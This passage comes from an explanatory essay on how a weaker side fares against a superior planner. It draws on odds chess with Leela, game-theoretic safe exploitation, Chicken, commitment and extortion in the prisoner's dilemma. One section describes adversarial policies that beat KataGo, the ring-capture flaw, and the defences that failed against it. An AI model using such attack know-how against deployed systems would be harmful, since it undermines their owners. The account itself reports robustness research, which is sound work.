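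The people who won had to play extremely well. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with those of the engine Stockfish, and every player who beat the bot scored at least 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%, and the best accuracy in a drawn game was 94%. These figures probably overstate the skill required a little, since good moves are easier to find once a position is simple and winning. But they fit the course of the games. The five winners simplified into endgames they could win, while the losers mostly went wrong in deep complications that masters can usually work out given enough time.

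In the other games, the bot won both times it started without a knight, once against the top-rated player. When it started without two knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one, and one of the draws followed a computer crash. Based on all the games, the organizers' report estimates that, at slow speeds, a player with an extra rook would need a rating of about 2400 to score half the points against the bot. A player with an extra knight would need about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 players were aged between 12 and 23. Young players are often better than their ratings, so the bot's true performance may have been higher than 2321.

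These estimates show roughly how much of a planning disadvantage extra material can offset. VnExpress puts Leela's rating in level chess above 3600, so an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points and an extra rook for about 1,200. In the Bradley-Terry model, 1,200 points is a thousandfold difference in strength. However, engine ratings come from games against other engines, and no person can play Leela evenly enough to check its rating.

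Larger handicaps also weaken the engine less than the traditional piece values suggest. Players learn to count a knight as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine, but those values apply to endgames. Results from odds games suggest values of about three, four and eight when the board is full. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played the engine at knight and rook odds in 2025. At knight odds, with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, he won one game, drew two and lost 13, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. That was a good result, because players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a single win. He expected to do much better at rook odds, but lost 9.5–4.5.

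Even an extra queen may not be enough to win a fast game. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of a four-game match in July 2025 between Jaan Ehlvest, once ranked fifth in the world, and a bot that starts without its queen. The bot won 3–1 with three minutes a game. Ehlvest, then 63, blamed his habit of moving faster than he needed to.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first strong titled player who could score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games against a bot. The bot played without its queen, and the player gave up only a knight. At three minutes a game, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move, and titled players played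 at least 400 more games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, claimed the prize with a total score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best result was 25–32, and only two other players scored around 30% or more. The bot used a network that its developers had trained for rook odds.

A similar challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with the bot starting each game without its two knights. Games were three minutes with no added time, and to win the challenge a player had to be ahead overall with at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength, although one international master had already beaten the bot convincingly in practice games with the extra second.

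### More time for the person

Most of these results come from blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. In the forum discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing, because people make blunders they would never make with an hour to think. Replying in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman accepted that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games. He compared a strong grandmaster playing blitz with an ordinary 2200-rated player who has half an hour. He added that long games for prizes are harder to arrange because cheating is harder to detect and few titled players will take part for a modest sum.

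Games at rook odds give the best comparison between fast and slow chess. The bot played 59 games against members of the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and scored 75% with a performance rating of 2909. In the slower games in Jerusalem, its rating was 2321. Kaufman puts the difference at about 600 points, compared with a usual estimate of 500 for the gap between blitz and slow chess. The engine moved at blitz speed in both cases, so only the human players had extra time.

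However, the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, while the players in Jerusalem averaged 2166. The bot's performance tends to rise with the strength of its opponents, so some of the 600-point gap may not be due to the time control. The young, underrated players in Jerusalem would also make the gap look larger than it is.

A gap of 600 points is still close to what the random-number game would predict. In a 60-move chess game, a player has five minutes at the blitz speed and two hours at the slow one, which is 24 times as long. If thinking time worked like compute in the random-number game, 24 times as much would add about 550 points. The agreement may be luck, but it suggests roughly how much a slower contest can help the side without the planner.

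Results at knight odds fit this picture. In fast games the trained network beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. In January 2025 it played eight slow games against Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) gives the bot's limit as 20,000 positions a move, and VnExpress reports that the bot replied instantly while Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin won 4.5–3.5. He took the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which give engines few chances to complicate the game. He lost the fifth after a miscalculation, and in the sixth and seventh he settled for draws while ahead in material.

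Small amounts of time matter too. When Kaufman added one second a move to the original three minutes, the queen-for-knight bot's performance fell by more than 100 points, though most people had already practised at the faster speed. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave a player over a minute more. Kaufman guesses that Nakamura, who scored 12.5% at knight odds, would break even with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. According to Cerioli and colleagues, one reason is that in games between people, players with more time keep up more tension before they simplify.

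### What chess leaves out

The rules of chess limit how much extra material helps. A player with an additional rook still moves one piece at a time, so the rook often stands idle while the engine attacks somewhere else. A larger army or a richer company can usually do several things at once, so odds chess probably makes planning look more powerful than it would be elsewhere. But the rules also restrict the planner. An engine can't recruit a new piece or find a move that its opponent has never heard of, while a good planner outside chess might do the equivalent of both.

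An engine can also rely on a calculation ten moves deep because nothing in chess is hidden. Cerioli and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody has complete measurements of the situation or of what an action will cost. A long plan based on bad information may fail at its first step, however well the planner reasons.

The bots also had an unusual amount of practice, playing hundreds of thousands of times against imitations of human players. Developers could build those imitations because people have recorded huge numbers of chess games. A government planning for a war or a financial crisis has few comparable cases to learn from. It cannot lose many times and start again, and its opponent cannot come back for a second day as Xiong did.

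Finally, the person at the board has to play alone. Kaufman withholds prizes from anyone he suspects of using an engine, and nobody may ask a friend for help or walk away from a bad position. In most other contests the weaker side can look for allies, hire advisers, refuse to fight on the other's terms, or try to get a planner of its own. Any of the players in Jerusalem could have expected to win with the extra rook if they had been able to consult even a modest engine.

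## Why exploiting an opponent is risky, and how opponents evade it

A chess engine that starts without its queen wins by setting traps, which work only if the other player falls into them. Exploiting any opponent likewise depends on a model of what that opponent will do. The model may be wrong, and an opponent who suspects what it predicts can do something else.

Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors, and the loser of each round pays the winner a dollar. Ben has been showing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Anna's best response is to show paper every time. She wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, averaging 25 cents a round. If Ben then switches to scissors, she loses a dollar a round, and each loss wipes out the average gain from four earlier rounds. If she had picked among the three moves at random with equal odds, she would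 have averaged zero whatever he did.

Ben may even have adopted the habit to mislead Anna. Favouring rock for 100 rounds would cost him about $25 against her paper, but he could win it all back with 25 rounds of scissors. Anna would probably notice sooner than that, but she couldn't be sure at once, because Ben would play scissors three times in a row one time in 64 even if he hadn't changed his strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* notes that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to deceptive opponents as well as to ordinary errors in the model.

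The same danger exists outside children's games. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) examines strategies tuned to an opponent who picks better moves more often than worse ones but still makes mistakes. In randomly generated zero-sum games, some of these strategies were highly exploitable by a perfectly rational opponent. A version that hedged against such an opponent was much less exploitable.

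### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced the hedge in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* and called it a restricted Nash response. Anna assumes that Ben follows her model of him with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts her most. She then plays an equilibrium strategy for this altered game. She plays the best response to the model if p is 1 and plays safe if p is 0. For Ben's rock habit, the calculation gives only three different strategies.

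| Anna's confidence in the model (p) | Her strategy | Average per round if the model is right | Average per round if Ben plays his best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Rock, paper and scissors equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +17 cents | −33 cents |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +25 cents | −$1 |

The compromise in the middle row keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. The trade-off can be even better in larger games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that, for certain values of p, a player can become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of the profit from exploiting the opponent.

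Anna still has to choose p, and that choice is a judgement about Ben that can be as wrong as the model. A planner may use a thousand of his past rounds to estimate his habits with high confidence, yet have no information about whether he is about to change them.

### Gambling with what the opponent gives away

Both strategies that profit from Ben's habit could leave Anna with less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when this is possible, which depends on whether the opponent makes what they call gifts.

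A gift is a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected score even against a player who is following an equilibrium strategy. Ben's rock habit is not a gift, because rock earns him as much as paper or scissors when Anna chooses with equal odds. The habit hurts him only if she leaves safe play to punish it. Rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts, so nobody can exploit an opponent in it without taking a risk.

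Suppose a player who shows a hand too late must pay the other a dollar. Each time Ben is late, Anna gains a dollar that she would have received even while playing safely. She can stake that dollar on a round of paper. If Ben shows scissors, she is back at zero, which is all she could have guaranteed anyway, and if he shows rock, she is further ahead. As long as she never risks more than she has gained from his penalties, her average over the match can't fall below the value of the game. *Safe Equilibrium* describes the general method as a best response to the model within a risk limit that changes as the game goes on.

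Anna must not count lucky wins as gifts. If she chooses with equal odds and wins three rounds in a row, she was just as likely to have lost them. If she gambles after lucky runs and plays safe after unlucky ones, Ben can show scissors whenever she gambles, and her average ends up below zero.

In complicated games, weak players often make gifts, such as blundering from a drawn chess position into a lost one or folding the best possible poker hand. A superior planner can therefore win much of what it wins in such games without modeling the opponent or taking extra risk. It takes on extra risk when it tries to win more than the opponent gives away.

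Separating the two is hard in practice, because in large games such as no-limit poker nobody knows an exact equilibrium strategy or the exact value. Jeary and Turrini replace the value with the worst result that the player's existing, approximate strategy could suffer. This floor is lower, but a player can calculate it. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) adds a fixed budget. Every strategy the player uses, including those meant only to find out how the opponent plays, must guarantee at least what the starting strategy guarantees, minus the budget. An error in the model can then erase the profit, but the average loss stays within the limit.

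A poker player usually doesn't see the cards of an opponent who folds, so the record of past hands is incomplete, and a model of the opponent built from it may be wrong even if the opponent isn't hiding anything. Programs can still learn from such records. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to reason over the hands already played and to depart from equilibrium play when opponents make mistakes.

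### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The owner of a planner can also be exploited. A strategy may beat every ordinary opponent and still have a consistent flaw that a specially designed opponent can use.

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. They could run a copy of KataGo on any position, but couldn't see the numbers inside its neural network. Their attacker learned only from its own side of games against this copy, which stayed fixed. When it looked ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

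The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker, using 14% of KataGo's training computing power, and it found a different flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

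The new attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72%. Yet human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo, beat the attacker.

A person can also use the flaw without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose. Other players have since used the method to beat several more top Go programs.

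KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo playing without search beat the original attacker in 94% of games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, along with two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, so they trained a new Go program using a vision transformer,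 which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Against all three defences, they could train a new attacker that often won.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
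| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions a move. More search helps KataGo defend itself. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attacker's win rate against that version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions.

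In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing power as training it to resist them. But the defences didn't carry over even to slightly different rings, which are no harder for a human to deal with, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage. They suspect that the flaw comes from how these programs train. A program that plays only against itself faces just one style of opponent and may never learn what a very different one could do.

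These results are only partly encouraging for someone whose opponent has a planner. The attackers had a lot of computing power and a copy of KataGo that never changed, but the owner of a secret planner would not hand out copies. A rival might still learn something from watching it play, as the human expert learned from game records, or might practise against a similar program. But when Wang and colleagues tried their attacker on two other superhuman programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. KataGo had also been public for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw, which suggests that people rarely find such weaknesses by themselves.

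### If the human can read the machine's strategy

With complete access to a machine's strategy, a person could in theory do better than the attackers of KataGo did. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) presents a theorem that no machine can be superhuman if its human opponent can read its strategy, always plays the best response to it, and cannot be predicted by the machine. The paper calls a machine superhuman if it does better than a representative human in at least one game, never does worse in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average.

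The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Each time a player continues, the total to be shared grows, and whoever stops gets the larger share. In the last round, a player earns more by stopping, so players who reason backwards from there stop at once and share very little. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. In experiments, people playing long versions of the centipede game overwhelmingly continue at first and earn much more.

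Suppose a machine plays this game against a human who can read its strategy. If it stops immediately more than three times in four, the threshold Ismail uses, it earns less than people typically do. If it continues more often than that, the human can see when it is likely to stop and choose the best moment to stop first. Over repeated games in which the players swap roles, the human then earns more than the machine, so the machine doesn't meet the definition of superhuman in either case.

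The proof requires a game that isn't zero-sum, because reading a safe strategy doesn't help an opponent in a zero-sum game. Ismail also compares the two players' earnings with each other, so a machine can be outperformed without being harmed. It may let the human take the larger share of a big total and still earn far more than it would by stopping at once.

When only one side has a planner, the weakest assumption is that the human can consult the machine's strategy, because the side with the planner has every reason to keep that strategy secret. Ismail accepts that without access the human has to respond to a guess, which may be wrong, and that a superhuman machine is then possible. Even access might not be enough. The researchers who attacked KataGo had a copy of it, but their search for a winning strategy still took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor.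 The theorem assumes that the human can do this kind of calculation in every game.

The theorem's assumption that the machine can't predict the human is also doubtful, since one purpose of a planner is to find patterns in an opponent's behaviour. *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), which presents a revised version of the theorem, shows that the contradiction disappears if any one of the assumptions is dropped. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that, as a result, a machine may outperform people in every game if they can't read or understand its strategy, can't work out the best reply, or are predictable. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument for making AI systems open to inspection, which Ismail recommends, than as a reason to think that people can always keep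 up with them.

### Avoiding what the opponent has prepared

A player without the opponent's planner can still make that planner less useful. Much planning happens before a contest starts, and it helps only if the expected situations arise.

Orton's *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* analyses games such as chess in which players have little time to think during play but a great deal beforehand. Before the game, each player can memorize strong moves for chosen positions. For example, a chess program that normally has one second a move might store the moves it would make after an hour's thought. The player makes the strong move immediately when a memorized position comes up, and plays at its usual strength in any other position. Each memorized position takes up a little of the player's limited memory.

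Against an opponent who always makes the same moves, a preparer needs to memorize only one line of play, up to the point where it has a clear advantage. If the opponent chooses between two moves at random on ten occasions, there are 1,024 lines to cover. Orton proves that a preparer can secure a share 1 − ε of the available gain by memorizing at most

L(1 − ε)e^(H/ε)

positions, where L is the maximum length of the game. H measures the randomness of the positions in which the preparer first gets a clear advantage, in units that count a fair coin toss as about 0.69. A fully predictable opponent has an H of zero, so fewer than L positions are enough. Orton also proves a result in the opposite direction. If a player does well in equilibrium against a preparer whose stored moves would otherwise always win, that player must be choosing moves at random, and the better the result, the more randomness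 it takes.

Perfect chess players would not need to randomize. But when players can't find perfect moves in the time available, what the opponent foresees matters, and a slightly worse move that the opponent hasn't studied can be the better choice.

Orton measured this trade-off with the chess engine Stockfish. One side had 10 milliseconds a move and chose randomly between its two best moves. The other side had the same time but could prepare by storing moves that had taken 50 milliseconds to find. Preparation worked very well against predictable play, but as the randomness increased, it worked less well and required more stored positions. Increasing the randomness helped up to a setting of one pawn, where the engine chose the worse of its two moves about 27% of the time if that move was a full pawn worse and about 48% of the time if it was a tenth of a pawn worse. Beyond that setting, the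 bad moves hurt the randomizing side more than the unpredictability helped it.

A match in July 2026 showed how an unusual move can defeat preparation aimed at a particular opponent. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, spent months studying KataGo before playing three games against it with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move in the first game was one people rarely play. Shin thought the move might have lost the program about one point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost.

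In the next game, KataGo opened with a long standard sequence that players had learned from AI programs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled. That left KataGo with less room to create complications, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the last game by 11.5. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it did not take desperate risks when behind, though he was not confident that he would beat it consistently at this handicap.

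### Topalov's computers and Anand's helpers

The 2010 world chess championship suggests that a better planning tool does not always decide a contest. Viswanathan Anand kept his title in Sofia against Veselin Topalov, who was about equally strong but had much better computers for preparing his games.

Topalov's team used a cluster of 112 processor cores. Anand's team started with eight-core machines and later got a 16-core one. According to Datta (2010), in *CHESS #630*, the cluster and exclusive rights to Rybka 4 reportedly cost over €110,000. Rybka had been the leading chess engine since 2006, and its makers held back the commercial release of version 4 until after the match. ChessBase's *Anand's helpers in Sofia* (2010) reports that Topalov also had access to an IBM supercomputer with 8,792 processors.

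Anand lost the first game because he misremembered his preparation and played a move too early. Orton's model includes a penalty for memorizing positions because a computer may find any number of good lines, but the player still has to remember them at the board.

When Anand's team found out about the cluster, they decided to avoid sharp openings in which a computer could work everything out in advance. In quieter positions, several moves are often about equally good, so the number of lines grows quickly and few of them lead to a clear advantage that Topalov could have prepared at home. Anand won two of his early games with White in one such opening, the Catalan. He was more predictable with Black, where he kept defending the same slightly worse endgame. Topalov repeatedly aimed for that endgame and won it in the eighth game.

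Anand then began using each opening for only one game. Each change made Topalov's work on the previous opening less useful and left him little time to study the next. For the twelfth and last game, Anand chose a solid defence, the Queen's Gambit Declined, because he wanted a sensible position that did not rely on surprise. He won with Black and kept his title by 6.5 to 5.5.

The choice was somewhat predictable. Anish Giri, a young grandmaster who had trained with Anand, guessed the exact variation the night before after ten minutes' thought. Anand had not chosen his openings at random, and he didn't need to as long as Topalov's team could not guess them early enough to prepare.

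Anand also reduced his disadvantage. Harvey Williamson, who worked with the makers of the rival engine Hiarcs, lent him a powerful computer for the whole match, which his team used to check the most critical lines. ChessBase's *Anand in Playchess* (2010) describes the help he got from other players. Four grandmasters worked with him throughout, and one of them, Rustam Kasimdzhanov, made a point of looking for weaknesses in the team's preparation. Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-ranked player, came to play practice games. The former champion Garry Kasparov checked a list of questions against his own notes and talked about Topalov's habits. Another former champion, Vladimir Kramnik, supplied opening ideas during the match.

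Anand found that people could explain why a move made sense and suggest ideas he could use at the board, while a computer often found an improvement for the wrong side. He also thought that strong hardware could discourage a player from using good lines because of an obscure problem the opponent might never find. So a better planner may help less than its strength suggests if its user can't absorb the results.

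The narrow score doesn't show how much Topalov's computers helped him. Anand won three games, Topalov won two, and they drew seven. If two equal players drew that often, each would win a twelve-game match outright about 41% of the time. If the computers had made Topalov 50 Elo points stronger than Anand, he would still have lost about 15% of such matches. With a 200-point advantage, he would hardly ever have lost, so the result is good evidence only against a very large effect.

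It also can't show which of Anand's measures worked, since he used them all at once. Topalov's team wasn't the only one with a planner, either. Datta notes that two free engines, Stockfish and Firebird, were already close in strength to Rybka 3, the version anyone could buy. Topalov could also use his computers only between games, whereas a player allowed to consult them during play would not have needed to guess Anand's openings.

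## Moving first and commitment: when the better planner loses

Advance knowledge of Anand's openings could only have helped Topalov, because a chess match is zero-sum. In games that aren't zero-sum, a player who can foresee the opponent's move sometimes does worse than one who can't. The opponent may choose an aggressive move because the player will foresee it and give way. The outcome then depends largely on who can commit first, and that may not be the better planner.

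### What a leader can secure

Suppose Anna supplies cakes to Ben's café. She chooses between cheap and good ingredients, and he chooses between a small and a large order before he can taste anything. The table gives their profits in dollars per delivery, Anna's first.

| | Ben: small order | Ben: large order |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: cheap ingredients** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Anna: good ingredients** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

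Cheap ingredients earn Anna a dollar more whatever Ben orders. If they choose at the same time, she uses cheap ingredients and Ben, expecting this, places a small order, so she earns $2. If she can commit to good ingredients before he orders, he places a large order and she earns $3. A promise isn't enough to commit her, because she would gain by breaking it once he had ordered, but a contract with a large penalty might be.

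She does better still by committing to good ingredients in 51% of deliveries, chosen at random. A large order then earns Ben $1.02 on average, two cents more than a small one, so he places large orders and Anna earns $3.49 on average. She can get as close as she likes to $3.50 by bringing the share closer to half. That limit is her leader payoff, which is what a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the opponent best-responds.

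In a zero-sum game, the leader payoff is just the value of the game, which Anna can secure without committing first.

Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that in other two-player games, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, apart from complications when the follower has several equally good replies. This is because Anna, as leader, could always commit to her own equilibrium strategy, and Ben's equilibrium strategy is a best response to it. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which the players follow signals from a shared random device, much as drivers follow a traffic light. With three or more players, most of these conclusions fail.

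The theorem applies to whichever player commits first. A planner helps find the best commitment, but in some games that commitment is obvious without one.

### Losing at Chicken by predicting perfectly

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or keep going straight. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) ranks each driver's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

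| | Ben: swerve | Ben: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Anna: straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither driver randomizes, the game has two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver can commit to going straight by ripping off the steering wheel in full view of the other, who then has to swerve or crash.

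Now suppose Anna can predict Ben's choice perfectly, and Ben knows it. If he decides to swerve, she will drive straight, and he gets a 2. If he decides to drive straight, she will swerve, because a 2 is better for her than a 1, and he gets a 4. So Ben drives straight and Anna swerves, even though he hasn't thrown away his steering wheel. They choose at the same moment, but her foresight puts her in the position of a player who moves second.

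Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two strategies each and neither is indifferent between any outcomes. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams counts six in which one player's omniscience guarantees the other's best outcome at the omniscient player's expense. One of the six is Chicken, the standard model of two sides that each want the other to back down.

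Ben needs very little ability to win this way. A commenter in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver.

In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013), Seeman builds a version of Chicken in which the weaker player lacks computing power. Two players receive the same large number, and anyone who factors it earns 1. If only one player factors it, the other earns 3. If neither does, both lose 10. One player has a quantum computer that can factor the number easily, and the other has an ordinary computer that can't. In the only equilibrium, the player with the quantum computer factors the number and earns 1, while the other earns 3. The weaker player would do better to refuse a free quantum computer, because if both players had one, the game would have two more equilibria, and that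 player would earn only 1 in each.

With Seeman's payoffs, predicting an opponent's move becomes a liability only when the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose both players can factor, and Anna acts on a prediction of what Ben will do. Ben earns 1 for certain by factoring. If he refuses, he earns 3 when she foresees it and loses 10 when she doesn't. Refusing gives him a higher average payoff if she is right more than 11 times in 13, or about 85% of the time. If she is right only 80% of the time, he does better by factoring. If Ben can show her that he has committed himself to refusing, her accuracy no longer matters.

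Brams proposed resolving the paradox by letting the players change their minds. In his theory of moves, play starts at one of the four outcomes, and the players take turns to switch strategies or stop. Only the final outcome counts. Suppose both drivers are swerving and Anna considers driving straight. Ben would respond by driving straight too. Anna would then have to swerve to escape the worst outcome, and Ben would stop there with his 4. That would leave her with a 2 instead of a 3, so she keeps swerving. Ben reasons the same way, so they stay at the compromise.

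This works only if the players can pass through the worst outcome unharmed. Governments in a standoff may be able to threaten a collision and then step back, but drivers can't swerve after they crash. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, the usual kind in which each player chooses a strategy.

Brams doesn't think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a game of Chicken, although many analysts have treated it as one. The United States imposed a naval blockade, the Soviet Union responded, and the Americans kept open the option of an air strike. Neither side wanted to take an irreversible step. The crisis was dangerous even though both sides could still back down, and President Kennedy put the chance of war at between a third and a half.

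### The tyranny of the weak

The weaker side can gain in the same way when a game repeats. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet match a player of unlimited reasoning ability against one who must use a finite automaton, the kind of simple machine that Ben-Porath studied. The automaton must also be connected, meaning that the opponent's moves can take it from any state to any other.

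A connected machine can't punish its opponent forever for an earlier move. The unlimited player can therefore experiment to learn how the machine works, then play the best response, without losing the chance of a good result. Gilboa and Samet show that this player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever connected machine it faces.

The limited player can take advantage of that by choosing a machine to which the opponent's best response favors the limited player. In repeated Chicken, a machine with a single state that always drives straight is enough. The unlimited player may crash a few times while testing it, but after that its best response is to swerve in every round. Gilboa and Samet call this "the tyranny of the weak". Against an opponent that could reason equally well, the unlimited player might hold out in the hope that it would give in, but a machine with one state cannot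 change its move.

In a repeated zero-sum game, the stronger player wins instead. Gilboa and Samet prove that, in the long run, the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton down to the payoff it can guarantee itself. Seeman proves a related result for constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Reducing a player's penalty for computation in such a game can't leave that player worse off in equilibrium. The weaker side has power in Chicken because both sides want to avoid the same outcome, and a zero-sum game has no such outcome.

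### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that exploit the opponent's self-interest, as always driving straight does in the game of chicken, but are much harder to recognize. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

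Suppose Anna and Ben play this game over and over. If neither ever cooperates, each averages 1 a round. Anna wants her average gain above that level to be three times Ben's. Writing A and B for their average payoffs, she wants

A − 1 = 3 × (B − 1).

Press and Dyson call the multiplier the extortion factor. Anna can enforce this relation whatever Ben does, and she needs to remember only the last round.

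| What happened last round | Anna's gain above 1, minus three times Ben's | Chance that Anna cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Anna cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with matrix algebra, but a shorter argument also works. To set her chance of cooperating, Anna starts from 1 if she has just cooperated and 0 if she hasn't, then adds 1/26 of the number in the middle column. After mutual cooperation, for example, her chance is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Over a long game, her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The middle column must then average zero too, which is the relation she wanted.

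If Ben always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and his opponent averages 3.73. If he never cooperates, they both get 1. Everything else he can do leads to a point on the line between these two results, so whenever he raises his average above 1, she gains three times as much as he does. If he cares only about his own payoff, he should cooperate every time.

Press and Dyson tested this on simulated players who kept changing their strategy in small steps that raised their own score. With an extortion factor of 5, every run they tried ended with the extortioner at the maximum of 3.94 and the other player at 1.59. A longer memory doesn't help the victim, because for any strategy that uses more of the history than the extortioner remembers, a simpler strategy gives the same scores.

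An extortioner's greed has a limit. As the factor rises, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the victim's approaches 1, so the victim has less reason to cooperate.

Ben could also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, in the hope that Anna will ask for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if Anna is watching and might change her strategy. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, refusing lowers Ben's payoff without getting her to ask for less.

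An extortioner can therefore easily exploit a planner that maximizes its own score against whatever behaviour it observes. The extortioner doesn't need a planner itself and only has to keep following four published probabilities. Commitment can also help against opponents who learn as they play, since a learner may end up giving a committed player close to the leader payoff.

### How people respond to extortion

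People don't always maximize their own scores. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The instructions did not reveal how long the game would last or whether the opponent was human. Two programs were extortionate. They limited the person's gain above the payoff for mutual betrayal to either a third or two-thirds of their own. The other two were generous, and lost more than the person did whenever the two players fell short of full cooperation. Against all four, people would have earned the most by cooperating every time.

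| Program's strategy | People who faced it | Program's average payoff per round |
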